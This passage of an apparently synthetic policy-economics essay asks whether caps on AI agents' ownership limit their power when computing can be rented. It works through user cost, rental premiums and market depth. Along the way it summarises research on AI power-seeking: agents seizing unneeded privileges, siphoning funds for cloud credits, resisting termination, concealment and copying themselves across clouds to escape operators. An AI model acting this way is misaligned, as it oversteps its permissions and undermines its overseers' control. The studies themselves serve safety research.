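# Ownership Caps on AI Agents and the Depth of Rental Markets

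## Limits on what an AI agent may own, and the objection from renting

An ownership cap on an AI agent limits the assets the agent may hold title to. An AI agent is a program, built on one or more large language models, that takes a task in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to own any computer processors, and the agent has a large calculation to finish. It can still use a thousand processors without breaking the cap by renting them over the internet from a cloud company for four hours.

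A stock is an amount held at a moment, such as ten processors, and a flow is an amount used or spent over a period, such as ten processor-hours. The agent in this case rented its processors, paying to use them for a period while someone else kept the title. Its stock of owned processors was therefore zero all day, but its flow was 4,000 processor-hours. An owner of four processors would have to run them day and night for about six weeks to use that much.

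Limits on flows are either spending limits, which cap the money an agent may pay out in a period, or usage limits, which cap physical units such as processor-hours. A usage limit of 500 processor-hours a day would have stopped the afternoon's calculation after thirty minutes, regardless of who owned the machines. According to the objection from renting, only limits on flows restrain a capable agent, because it can rent whatever an ownership cap forbids it to own.

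Some American legislators have drafted bills that would set the cap at zero, the strictest possible limit. Section 1357.05 of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025–2026) would deny AI systems the legal capacity to own, control or hold title to property, including real estate, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. Bills in Missouri and Wisconsin also say that an AI cannot own property, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have already banned legal personhood for AI. These measures mainly concern personhood and who is responsible for harm. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) is more openly concerned with power. It counts holding property among the powers that persons have and argues that granting AI systems almost any rights would start a slide towards human disempowerment.

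### Why resources stand in for power

No instrument measures an agent's power directly, so people who want to limit power look for something they can count. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, because having more options makes it more likely that one of them leads to an outcome the agent's objectives favour. Resources increase those options, and Carlsmith lists money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence, all of which help with a very wide variety of objectives. An agent that plans well and models the world accurately would therefore tend to seek them whatever its final goal, a hypothesis known as instrumental convergence. Carlsmith treats it as an empirical claim that could be false for some systems. For instance, training might produce agents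 that plan strategically but don't choose plans that involve gaining power.

Carlsmith gives the example of an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The teams were rewarded only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with the blocks. The seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. Nobody in the game owned anything, but the hiders gained the use of the blocks and the ability to keep the seekers from using the ramp, even though the hiders had no direct use for it themselves. Ownership normally brings both advantages, while a short rental lets the renter use something but keep it from others only until the lease ends.

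In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) draw a stronger link between resources and power. They argue that agents face a "hard resource constraint": any agent with a goal needs resources to reach it, above all computing power, without which it cannot run. They compare computing power with food. A person needs food to think, but a second dinner does not make anyone think twice as much, whereas an agent with more computing power can run more copies of itself, reason for longer and keep more in memory. Whoever controls the supply therefore has leverage over the agent, even if the agent fears nothing and does not care about its own survival. They also count legal permissions as resources, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery or the accredited status that some private investments require.

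The scholars say in some places that agents must "hold and use property" and in others that they need access to resources. An agent cannot run without processors, but it can run on rented ones, so this fact establishes only the need for access. The scholars' own example of failure supports this point, since a badly managed AI-run company goes under when it has no money left for computing power, an ongoing expense.

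Ownership serves a separate purpose in their proposal. They want agents to act through companies that own assets, so that a court can take some of those assets when an agent does harm. The prospect of that loss gives the agent a reason to behave. An agent that rents everything and keeps a small balance has little for a court to take. On this view, a very low ownership cap has a drawback even where it works, because it shrinks the penalty the law can impose.

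### Whose holdings count

Software generally has no legal identity, so an agent "owns" things through an account, a company, or its principal (the person or organisation it acts for). A cap must specify which of these holdings count towards it.

Accounts are the most familiar route. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes several products that let agents buy things for consumers over existing payment networks or from ordinary bank accounts, and efforts to give agents currency on a blockchain. The person who sets up such an account can restrict it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's wallet, the software that holds and pays out its money, support spending caps, time limits, restrictions on which assets it may hold or trade, lists of approved counterparties and emergency revocation. A principal could therefore use the same wallet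 to set an ownership cap, a spending limit or both.

Arbel and colleagues favour an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run, which could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. They envisage a public register of what each agent may do on the company's behalf, such as deal in one class of asset but not another, or commit the company to no more than $10,000. They also suggest that voters might adopt a licensing regime that ties an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness, which would amount to a cap that rises with good conduct. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* describes a similar plan for an "artificial intelligence company" that could hold and sell property at an agent's direction, inside a supervised trial. The plan's two proposers, Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of the firm Norm Ai, argue in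 Fortune (2026) that prohibition would fail, and that a legal form gives the law a defined entity to hold responsible and liable for damages.

An agent may try to get around a cap on each company by founding a second one. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage this, though the effect depends on how much the agent stands to gain.

Another difficulty is deciding how much of the principal's property should count towards the agent's cap. If all of it counts, a cloud company could not deploy an agent without its own data centres breaching the cap, but if none of it counts, the agent can use the principal's machines without limit. The Ohio bill attributes all assets that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for the system. Under that rule the agent's holdings are always zero, whether it manages a laptop or a warehouse full of processors,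 so the cap does not limit what the agent can do with them. The bill's word "controlling" might cover more than legal ownership, but nothing in the bill prevents the responsible person from renting processors for the agent to use.

A cap must also specify whether it covers money. The Ohio bill includes financial accounts, but a rule that only bans owning processors lets the agent accumulate money and rent them. Even a cap that covers money limits only the agent's balance at any moment. An agent that may never hold more than $1,000 can still spend $24,000 a day if it earns and spends $1,000 every hour.

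### The argument in four premises

The objection from renting can now take a form in which each step is open to separate challenge.

1. *Power comes from use, not title.* This is false if title gives an agent something that use does not, such as collateral for a loan or a lasting right to keep rivals out.
2. *An agent can hire every resource that matters.* This is false if some resource its plans depend on has no rental market, or if the suppliers refuse to deal with agents.
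3. *The rental markets are deep and cheap enough to replace what the agent would have owned.* This is false if the price climbs steeply, or supply runs out, before the agent has hired that much.
4. *Hired resources do what owned ones do.* This is false if a supplier can watch, interrupt or withdraw the resource in ways that an owner would not have to put up with.

*Therefore* an ownership cap limits little, and only limits on flows matter.

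The argument applies especially well to agents that support themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers AI systems that could earn revenue online, pay for their own computing power and services, and copy themselves across several cloud platforms to keep running without a human operator. Such an agent might grow large without owning a machine, and a cap on physical assets would not constrain it. The paper adds that today's agents typically depend on computing power that a human operator provides. For these agents, the operator's budget already limits flows.

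The claim that an agent can hire everything that matters is the most sweeping of the four, and a single exception may refute it. If a plan needs processors, electricity and a non-transferable licence, an agent without the licence cannot carry out the plan itself, however cheap processors are. It may still be able to hire a firm that has the licence, in which case the exception becomes a matter of cost. Availability also depends on the buyer. Arbel and colleagues consider an agent that copies itself out of its developer's control and has no registered company behind it. They argue that if most agents did business through registered companies, a seller of computing power would prefer those customers because the courts enforce their contracts. The market could then be nearly closed to an agent without a company while remaining open to others.

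Rented resources may not fully substitute for owned ones, because someone else can shut them off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, disputes that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because although the agent can trade without human approval at each step, whoever operates the models and servers it relies on can still shut them down. This is only partly an objection to renting, since people can also cut the power to a machine that an agent owns, or obtain a court order to seize it. Ownership changes who can do this and how quickly. That difference may matter little for a calculation that takes an afternoon, but it could decide whether a plan that must run undisturbed for years succeeds.

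Rental markets vary in how deep and cheap they are, both from one market to another and over time. Success in renting a thousand processors for four hours is poor evidence that an agent could rent a million for a year. The conclusion that a cap "limits little" is therefore more accurate in some cases than in others. Testing it requires comparing the rent with the user cost, which is what an asset costs its owner per period, and calculating the cap's bite, which is the share of the agent's attainable resource use that the cap removes once the agent has adjusted.

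The premises also support only half of the conclusion. If all four are true, an ownership cap restrains an agent very little. The claim that "only limits on flows matter" needs separate support, because the weakness of ownership caps does not make spending or usage limits effective. Those limits have their own weaknesses. For example, an agent might easily divide its spending among several accounts.

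### Measuring what an agent takes beyond its needs

A cap that limits an agent to what it needs requires someone to tell need from excess. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tries to measure that excess. In its benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, a language model administers an isolated Linux computer. The researchers define the minimum resources and permissions required for each task and treat anything the model takes beyond that minimum as a sign of power-seeking. In one task, the model must create a user account called "auditor" that can only read the system logs. A model that also gives itself unrestricted access without a password has taken more than the task requires.

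The researchers sort such behaviour into five categories: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment, and concealment. Their examples of resource acquisition are diverting processor time from other programs and siphoning funds to buy cloud credits. Cloud credits pay for time on someone else's machines, so the second example is renting. Neither example requires the model to legally own anything.

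The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run consisted of ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The researchers varied whether the instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests, and whether they included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Each model did ten runs under each of the four combinations, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro also read and judged the logs, and human reviewers checked a share of its verdicts.

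The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82 per cent, as power-seeking. Reviewers upheld 40 of these and overruled 11. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores for resource acquisition averaged 0.87 per cent before correction, with GPT-5-mini highest at 3.7 per cent. The termination threat did not increase power-seeking. The judge flagged seven tasks (1.00 per cent) with the threat alone and fourteen (2.00 per cent) with plain instructions, though these counts are too small to support a conclusion. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers ordered Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to persist despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

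The low rates are good evidence that these models seldom grabbed resources in short, routine jobs. Some of the flagged cases were probably not grabs. Gemini 2.5 Pro often read the list of coming tasks as permission to start on them, which looks more like a misunderstanding than an attempt to gain resources. But the judge flagged longer tasks more often, from 1.0 per cent of those that a model finished within five turns to 8.7 per cent of those that took 16 to 20. Azarm and colleagues think that tasks lasting days or weeks might bring out behaviour that their runs were too short to show. The reviewers also read only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had cleared, and assumed that the rest were clean too.

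The published rates are not enough to test the objection from renting, because they measure the share of tasks in which a model overstepped, not how far it overstepped. A model that kept one needless permission and a model that rented a thousand needless processors would each add one flagged task to the count. The tasks also involve maintaining a single Linux machine, which gives a model little occasion to buy or rent computing resources. A test of the objection would have to give the agent a budget and a price list, forbid it to own processors in half of the runs, and compare the processor-hours it used with and without the ban.

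## When renting is as good as owning, and how to measure what a cap removes

Suppose throughout that the cap covers processors but not money. Economic theory predicts that in a competitive market without frictions such as taxes or search costs, the agents forbidden to own processors would use exactly as many processor-hours as the others for the same money. This result supports the premise that power comes from using processors rather than owning them, at least for the amount of use. It also provides a baseline, because any disadvantage a real cap causes an agent must come from some difference between the real market and the ideal one.

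### The rent an owner pays itself

A processor is useful for the calculations it performs. The economist Dale Jorgenson generalized this idea in *Capital Theory and Investment Behavior* (1963), which treats capital, meaning durable things such as machines and buildings, as something a firm accumulates for the services it yields. *The Measurement of Capital* points out that because capital lasts, the value of using it for a year differs from the value of owning it. The rent a firm pays for a machine shows what a year's use is worth, but a firm that owns the machine in effect pays itself a rent that nobody records.

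Jorgenson and Siebert (1968), in *Optimal Capital Accumulation and Corporate Investment Behavior*, subtract this implicit rent from a firm's revenue when calculating profit. The idea seems to describe real decisions fairly well. In their earlier tests on large American manufacturers, a theory based on the implicit rent explained investment better than theories based on liquidity, expected profits or the use of existing capacity.

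User cost is the size of that implicit rent. Schreyer, Diewert and Harrison (2005), in *Cost of Capital Services and the National Accounts*, derive it by imagining a producer that buys an asset at the start of a period, uses it normally and sells it at the end. The obvious cost is the purchase price minus the expected resale price. But the producer has also tied up the purchase price for the whole period, and that money could have earned interest elsewhere. Their formula stops there. A processor also needs electricity, cooling, floor space and repairs, so the full sum is:

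user cost = interest on the purchase price + expected loss of value + running costs

In an illustrative example, a processor costs $30,000 and interest at 10 per cent comes to $3,000 a year. The owner expects to sell the processor for $20,000 after a year, a loss of $10,000, and running it for that year costs $4,520. The total is $17,520 over 8,760 hours, so the user cost is $2.00 per processor-hour. People sometimes mistake depreciation for the whole cost of using an asset, which Schreyer and colleagues correct by pointing to what a rental company must charge for. Depreciation alone would give $1.14 an hour here, little more than half the user cost.

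The loss of value has two sources. A year-old processor has less working life left than a new one, and the price of new processors may fall as better designs appear. If ageing takes a sixth off the price and new processors of the same quality become a fifth cheaper, $30,000 shrinks first to $25,000 and then to $20,000. A common shortcut, which Schreyer and colleagues trace to the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, is to multiply the purchase price by the sum of the real interest rate and the depreciation rate. This assumes that the asset's price keeps pace with prices in general. If general prices are stable, the shortcut gives $8,000 for the processor's interest and loss of value instead of $13,000, because it leaves out the falling price of new processors.

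All of this depends on a forecast of the resale price, because an owner must set the asking rent at the start of the year, before anyone knows that price.

### Why competition pulls the rent towards user cost

An investor can put money in the bank, or buy equipment, rent it out and resell it. According to *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, the two must earn the same return if there are no taxes or frictions. Suppose the user cost of a processor is $2.00 an hour. If processors rented for $2.50, investors would buy more of them to rent out, and the extra supply would push the rent down to $2.00. If they rented for $1.80, owners would sell them and bank the money, and the shrinking supply would push the rent back up to $2.00.

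Lewellen, Long and McConnell (1976), in *Asset Leasing in Competitive Capital Markets*, reach the same result by adding up the accounts of both parties. When a firm leases a machine that it would otherwise have bought, the lessor pays the purchase price, claims the tax deductions for depreciation, keeps the resale value and receives the lease payments. The lease only moves cash flows between the two firms, so their combined cash flow is the same as it would have been without the lease. Any payment that made one firm better off would make the other worse off, so the only price acceptable to both is the one at which leasing costs exactly as much as buying.

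The argument still holds when firms borrow. Lenders will lend less to a firm that has promised lease payments, but correspondingly more to the firm that receives them.

The economist Paul Samuelson argued more broadly in 1957 that in a perfectly competitive model "it really doesn't matter who hires whom" (quoted in Palermo). Workers who rent machines produce and earn the same as workers employed by the machines' owners. If a cap barred an agent in that model from owning something at $2.00, the agent could rent it at $2.00 and could still use as much as before.

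The model needs many assumptions. Lewellen and colleagues say the lessor and lessee must be alike in their tax rates, purchase prices, terms for deducting depreciation, resale values and borrowing policies. A table of leasing cash flows from Smith and Wakeman (1985) also includes maintenance and the cost of making the contract. The full list for an agent under an ownership cap is as follows.

- The agent and the supplier would pay the same price for a processor and get the same price when they sold it.
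- They pay tax at the same rate and deduct depreciation on the same terms.
- They pay the same interest rate and borrow as much as the asset will support.
- Transaction costs are zero, both for renting and for buying and reselling.
- Renters treat the asset as carefully as owners do.
- Everyone expects the same resale price, and nobody charges for the risk of being wrong.
- An owner has work for the processor every hour, or can rent out the idle hours.
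- A rented processor does everything an owned one does, for as long as the agent needs it.
- There are many competing suppliers, they will deal with the agent, and its own demand does not raise the rent.
- The cap does not stop the suppliers from owning processors.

Some of these failures would make renting cheaper than owning. A supplier that buys thousands of processors may get a discount, though Lewellen and colleagues doubt that such savings amount to much. They also find that a difference in tax rates can favour either renting or owning, contrary to the usual advice that leasing is worthwhile when the lessor's rate is higher.

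Idle time can matter more. Suppose the owner in the example cannot rent out spare hours and saves the running costs whenever the processor is off, but interest and lost value still accumulate. An owner with work for only half the hours pays about $3.48 for each useful one. Renting at $2.50 is cheaper unless the owner can keep the processor busy about three-quarters of the time. An agent with only occasional large jobs may therefore never want to own more than the cap allows.

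Careless use, by contrast, can make renting more expensive than owning. Eisfeldt and Rampini (2005), in *Leasing, Ability to Repossess, and Debt Capacity*, assume that rented equipment loses value faster because the user does not bear the loss. Even a competitive lessor must then charge more than the equipment would cost a user who owned it, which creates a rental premium without any monopoly. The problem is probably smaller for a processor that stays in the supplier's building than for a hired van.

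Lewellen and colleagues expected market pressure to remove most gaps between the cost of leasing and buying fairly quickly, but American housing is evidence against relying on that. BLS, the US labour statistics agency, accepts that user costs and rents would be identical without risk or transaction costs, but says that actual estimates diverge markedly for long periods. Verbrugge (2009), in *The Puzzling Divergence of Rents and User Costs, 1980-2004*, found large gaps both nationally and within metropolitan areas, and they persisted when he used other measures of house prices and rents. The gaps looked like a failure of arbitrage, the buying and selling that should close them, but Verbrugge attributes much of the puzzle to transaction costs, which could make the gaps unprofitable to exploit.

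Houses are slow and expensive to sell, so the gap may well be smaller for more standard goods. Still, measuring the effect of a cap requires comparing the actual rent with the user cost.

### Shadow price and bite

A cap of 6,000 processors has no effect on an agent that would own 5,000 without a cap. A cap of 1,000 stops the agent from buying more, but it loses nothing if it can rent the other 4,000 at its own user cost. If the rent is higher, the cap leaves it worse off. An auditor would count 1,000 owned processors in both cases, so the agent's holdings alone cannot show whether the cap restrains it.

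The shadow price of a cap is what the agent would gain if the cap rose by one unit. It is the most that the agent would pay for permission to own one more processor, on top of the cost of the processor itself. It is zero if the agent never reaches the cap, and also zero if it can replace what the cap forbids at no extra cost. (Jorgenson and Siebert use "shadow price" for an owner's implicit rent, which is a different quantity.)

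Bite, the share of attainable use that the cap removes, measures the whole loss. In a hypothetical example, an agent can spend $10,000 an hour on processors. The user cost is $2.00 per processor-hour, and the rent is $2.50 however many processors the agent hires.

The agent owns 5,000 processors with no cap and rents 4,000 with a cap of zero. The cap removes 1,000 of the 5,000, so the bite is 20 per cent.

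With a cap of 1,000 processors, the agent owns 1,000 at a cost of $2,000 an hour and spends the remaining $8,000 renting 3,200 more, for a total of 4,200. The cap prevents it from owning four-fifths of the processors it would otherwise own, but the bite, the share of computing power removed, is only 16 per cent because renting makes up most of the difference.

The shadow price of the cap is $0.50 an hour, the gap between rent and user cost, because the agent saves that much on each extra processor it may own. With that $0.50 it can rent another fifth of a processor, so permission to own 1,000 raises its total from 4,000 to 4,200. The shadow price stays at $0.50 an hour until the cap reaches 5,000, then drops to zero.

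The general formula follows from the same steps. An agent with an hourly budget *B* can use *B* / user cost processors if it owns them and *B* / rent if it must rent them all. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the share it keeps, which is user cost / rent. The rest is the bite of a zero cap:

bite = 1 − user cost / rent

As long as the rent does not rise with the quantity hired, a ban on owning removes the same share from an agent that spends $100 an hour as from one that spends $1 million, because the budget cancels out. A cap above zero removes that share multiplied by the fraction of the agent's desired holdings that the cap forbids. For example, if a ban would remove 20 per cent and the agent wants to own 5,000 units, a cap of 1,000 forbids 80 per cent of those holdings and so removes 16 per cent.

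| Rent per processor-hour | Processors the agent can rent for $10,000 an hour | Bite of a zero cap |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 5,000 | 0% |
| $2.50 | 4,000 | 20% |
| $3.00 | 3,333 | 33% |
| $4.00 | 2,500 | 50% |
| $20.00 | 500 | 90% |
| No rental market | 0 | 100% |

If the user cost is $2.00, a ban on owning would halve the agent's computing power only if the rent were $4.00. A premium that large would attract new suppliers in a competitive market, though this might take years if processors were scarce.

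Bite measures processor-hours, so an agent's chance of reaching its goal may fall by more or less than the bite. A calculation that needs 40,000 processor-hours takes eight hours on 5,000 processors and ten on 4,000. The two-hour delay is trivial if nothing depends on when the calculation finishes, but it could be decisive in a race against a rival.

### Agents that could not afford to buy

So far we have assumed that the agent can buy 5,000 processors, which cost $150 million at $30,000 each. To pay in cash, an agent with $10,000 an hour to spend would have to save all of it for 15,000 hours, or more than twenty months. It could start renting 4,000 processors with $10,000 for the first hour.

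Suppose the agent has $3 million and cannot borrow. Its capacity then depends far more on renting than on owning. With no cap, it could own 100 processors and rent another 3,920 on the same hourly budget. A ban on owning would reduce its total from 4,020 to 4,000, a loss of 0.5 per cent. If the rental market closed instead, the agent would have only the 100 it owned.

A frictionless credit market would remove the difficulty, because the agent could borrow the $150 million against the processors. Finance textbooks use a similar argument to dismiss the leasing industry's claim that leasing "preserves capital". Eisfeldt and Rampini defend the claim. When an American firm enters Chapter 11 bankruptcy, it must either keep up its lease payments or return the asset, whereas the law temporarily bars a secured lender from seizing its collateral. Because a lessor can recover the asset more easily than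 a secured lender can, it can extend more credit.

The processor from the earlier example will be worth $20,000 in a year. Suppose a lender would lose 30 per cent of that in recovering it from a borrower who defaults. At 10 per cent interest, the lender will advance at most $12,727, so the buyer must put up the other $17,273. Leaving running costs aside, a lessor that can recover the processor without loss can rent it out for the year for $11,818, paid in advance. This weakens one argument for why title matters, which is that an owner can use its assets as collateral. Borrowing against a processor only gives the owner back part of a purchase price that a renter never had to pay.

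The pattern appears in American manufacturing. Using the 1992 census of manufacturers, Eisfeldt and Rampini estimated that the smallest tenth of firms rented more than 46 per cent of their capital and the largest tenth rented about 11 per cent. Firms with low dividends and weak cash flow also rented more. If agents behave like these firms, an ownership cap will mostly affect rich agents. The comparison is loose, since the firms rented buildings and machinery, and even the smallest owned about half of what they used.

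A shortage of cash also raises the user cost. In Eisfeldt and Rampini's model, a firm that cannot borrow freely earns more than the market rate of interest on an extra dollar. The calculation should therefore use the agent's own return on cash instead of the 10 per cent. At a return of about 25 per cent, the user cost of the $30,000 processor rises to $2.50 an hour, the same as the rent. An agent with a higher return than that would choose to rent, so a ban on owning would not affect it.

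A cap that also counted money would restrict purchases much more than rentals. With a maximum balance of $1,000, the agent could not pay cash for a single processor, but it could still rent one out of a steady income.

### When prices fall and owners lose

Owners can do worse than renters. Suppose the $30,000 processor is worth only $12,000 after a year, not the expected $20,000. Owning it would have cost $2.91 an hour that year, while renting cost $2.50. For $10,000 an hour, an agent could have owned about 3,430 processors or rented 4,000. A cap that forced the agent to rent would have saved it money, and the formula gives a bite of about minus 17 per cent.

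Processor markets have come close to this. When rents for the H100, an Nvidia processor for AI work, were falling by 40 per cent or more a year, Latent Space calculated that buyers of new H100s should expect a loss if they rented them out for less than $1.65 an hour. Even at $2.85, they would barely beat the stock market, assuming the processors were rented out every hour.

*Valuation of asset leasing contracts* explains that an operating lease lets the user cancel at any time. Unlike an owner, the user can therefore hand the asset back when cheaper ones appear. The lessor then bears the loss, and the paper cites the collapse of two leasing firms, O.P.M. Leasing Services and Itel, as evidence of how much this right matters. Lessors have to charge for the right, so part of the $0.50 premium in the example may pay for insurance against falling prices. If so, the 20 per cent bite overstates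 what the agent loses.

The objection is sound in hindsight, but a cap does not help an agent that forecasts well, because an agent that expected the price to collapse would have rented anyway. A cap saves money only for an agent that would otherwise have bought by mistake. When the user cost includes the agent's own correct expectations, the lowest possible bite is zero.

Rents are hard to forecast. One-year H100 contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, when most observers expected rents to keep falling, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35. A separate index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The expected fall did not happen, so an agent that a cap had kept from buying in October 2025 would have paid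 higher rents instead of avoiding a loss.

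## Market depth and how much can be hired before prices rise or supply runs out

The 20 per cent figure in the worked example depends on the rent staying at $2.50 whether the agent hires forty processors or four thousand. Some markets have a nearly constant rent for small orders, but none has one for orders of every size. A large enough order uses up the cheap offers, then the expensive ones, and eventually everything for hire. The objection's third premise, that rental markets can replace what an agent would have owned, is true only for agents whose orders stay below the point where supply runs out.

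### Depth, spread, price impact, resilience and thickness

Traders call a market liquid when they can deal in it easily, but the word covers several properties. *Measuring Liquidity in Financial Markets* (2002), an International Monetary Fund working paper, lists five of them and says that no single measure of liquidity is universally accepted.

Market depth is how much an agent can hire before the price rises materially or supply runs out. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) defines it exactly, in a model of a securities market, as the order size that moves the price by one dollar. By that definition, if hiring 1,600 processors raises the rent from $2.50 to $3.50, the depth is 1,600 processors.

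The bid-ask spread is the gap between the price at which a trader can immediately buy and the lower price at which they can immediately sell. For a renter, it is the difference between the rent they pay for a processor and the rent they would get by subletting it. A market can have a tiny spread and still be shallow. Suppose an agent can hire processors at $2.50 and sublet them at $2.48, but only fifty are on offer at $2.50 and the next one costs $6. This market is deep enough for an agent that needs ten processors but not for one that needs a thousand. Physical assets often have wide spreads. *An Empirical Equilibrium Model of a Decentralized Asset Market* (Gavazza, 2016) reports that users paid an average of $7.98 million for business jets bought from each other, while dealers paid $7.07 million, about 11 per cent less.

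Price impact is the change in price that an order causes. Where the price rises in a straight line, price impact is one divided by depth, so at a depth of 1,600 each extra processor adds a sixteenth of a cent to the hourly rent. That formula does not hold where supply ends abruptly. A cloud company with a fixed price list might hire out 1,000 processors at $2.50 each and then have none left. The price impact is zero up to the last processor, but the market is only 1,000 processors deep.

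In Kyle's model, dealers raise the price when they receive a large order because the buyer may know more than they do about the asset's value. By contrast, a large order for processors usually raises the rent because the cheapest machines are now busy. This effect fades when suppliers add more machines.

Resilience is how fast price and supply recover after a large order. Imagine two markets in which the same order raises the rent from $2.50 to $4.00. In one, suppliers switch on idle machines and the rent is back at $2.50 the next day. In the other, manufacturers have to build new processors and the rent stays high for a year. The markets are equally deep, but an agent that needs processors all year would much prefer the resilient one.

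Thickness is the number of traders and units in a market. *What have we learned from market design?* (Roth, 2008) argues that a marketplace has to attract enough potential participants to work well, but that thickness can cause congestion, in which people run out of time to consider their alternatives. American hospitals had this problem in the 1940s when they recruited new doctors. By the time a hospital's first choice had turned it down, its next choices had often accepted jobs elsewhere.

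A thick market, with many suppliers, may have no depth. If fifty suppliers own 10,000 processors between them and have rented out every one on a year-long contract, a newcomer can't hire any today. A thin market with only one supplier is deep if that supplier has 20,000 idle processors on offer at $2.50, but only for as long as the supplier chooses not to raise the price.

### When the agent's own orders raise the rent

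Suppose the rent in dollars per processor-hour is now

rent = 2.50 × (1 + *h*/*D*)

where *h* is the number of processors the agent hires and *D* is the number at which the rent has doubled to $5.00. The agent pays this rent on every processor, including the first. If *D* is 4,000 and the agent has $10,000 an hour, the number it can hire solves

*h* × 2.50 × (1 + *h*/4,000) = 10,000

Under a ban on owning, the agent hires about 2,470 processors at $4.05 each. With no cap, it would own 5,000 at a user cost of $2.00 each. The ban therefore cuts the number of processors it uses by about 51 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when the rent is constant. The formula from the constant-rent example still applies if the rent in it is the $4.05 that the agent ends up paying.

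The change has little effect on an agent with $100 an hour to spend. It can hire about 39.6 processors instead of owning 50, or about 21 per cent fewer.

| Hourly budget | Processors owned with no cap | Processors hired under a ban | Rent paid | Bite of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50 | 39.6 | $2.52 | 21% |
| $1,000 | 500 | 366 | $2.73 | 27% |
| $10,000 | 5,000 | 2,470 | $4.05 | 51% |
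| $100,000 | 50,000 | 10,800 | $9.25 | 78% |
| $1,000,000 | 500,000 | 38,000 | $26.28 | 92% |

The same cap in the same market therefore restricts large agents far more than small ones. This is attractive to someone who mainly worries about very powerful agents, because a single rule restrains the agents with the most money and barely affects the others. The effect depends on the agent's budget relative to *D*, so an agent with ten times the money in a market ten times as deep would lose the same share. At very large budgets, an agent has to spend about four times as much to hire twice as many processors.

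Permission to own a few processors is also more valuable when hiring raises the rent. With a cap of 1,000, the $10,000 agent spends $2,000 an hour on its own processors and the other $8,000 on hiring about 2,100, for a total of 3,100. This is more than 600 above what it could hire under a complete ban, compared with a gain of 200 when the rent was constant, because each processor the agent owns also keeps down the rent on those it hires. Starting from a complete ban, the shadow price of the cap is about $3.59 an hour, up from $0.50.

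Some of this loss comes from hiring quickly. Kyle quotes the economist Fischer Black, who described a liquid market as one in which a trader pays a premium to buy a large block immediately but can buy the same amount over a long period at close to the current price. Suppose a calculation needs 40,000 processor-hours and the market offers the same terms every hour. An agent that hires 4,000 processors for ten hours pays $5.00 per processor-hour, or $200,000 in total. If it hires 400 processors for a hundred hours, it pays $2.75 per processor-hour, or $110,000 in total. A cap would therefore constrain a large agent with a deadline the most.

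Bargaining can also reduce the loss. If the agent could pay $2.50 for the first processor and the higher rents only on later ones, its $10,000 would hire about 2,930 processors and the bite would be 41 per cent. A supplier might offer a discount for a large order placed a year ahead, because it would have time to install the machines. The straight line is only a convenient assumption. In a real market, the rent might stay flat for the first few thousand processors and then rise sharply, in which case medium-sized agents would lose no more than small ones.

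### When buying raises prices too

The table assumes that an agent can buy 500,000 processors without raising their price, which is implausible. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the purchase price of an Nvidia H100 rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 during the 2023 shortage, and that speculators began to hoard the chips. It also reports that Nvidia has more than 80 per cent of the market for such processors, so the company largely sets the price.

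When a buyer's order pushes up the purchase price, the user cost can rise by a larger percentage than the price does. Suppose a large order raises the price of the $30,000 processor by 10 per cent, to $33,000, and the increase has faded by the time the owner resells it for $20,000. The owner loses $13,000 of value instead of $10,000 and pays $300 more in interest, so the user cost rises from $2.00 to $2.38 an hour, or by 19 per cent.

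Suppose the user cost rises with the number of processors owned in the same way that the rent rises with the number hired, also doubling at 4,000. With no cap, the agent with $10,000 an hour can then own only about 2,900 processors. It can still hire 2,470, so the bite of a ban falls from 51 per cent to 15 per cent. The ranking of agents also reverses, with a bite of about 20 per cent for the agent with $100 an hour and 11 per cent for the agent with $1 million, because the richest agent would face a high cost per processor whether it owned or hired.

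A cap therefore binds large agents more only if the market for buying processors is deeper than the market for renting them. If it takes 40,000 purchases to double the user cost but only 4,000 rentals to double the rent, the cap's bite is 21 per cent for the agent with $100, 45 per cent for the one with $10,000 and 69 per cent for the one with $1 million.

Either the rental market or the purchase market for processors can be the deeper one at a given time. Over several years they are closely linked, because a supplier that wants to rent out more processors has to buy them from the same manufacturers as everyone else. Over a few days they can differ a great deal. A ban on buying barely restricts an agent when cloud companies have idle machines and manufacturers have a waiting list, but it may leave the agent with almost no supply when the cloud machines are all on long contracts and a dealer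 has new ones in stock.

Hoarding is an exception to this, because the hoarder wants to hold processors rather than use them. An ownership cap stops an agent from stockpiling processors in the hope of a shortage. The agent could still hire processors and leave them idle to keep rivals from using them, but it would have to pay rent the whole time.

### When no price obtains more

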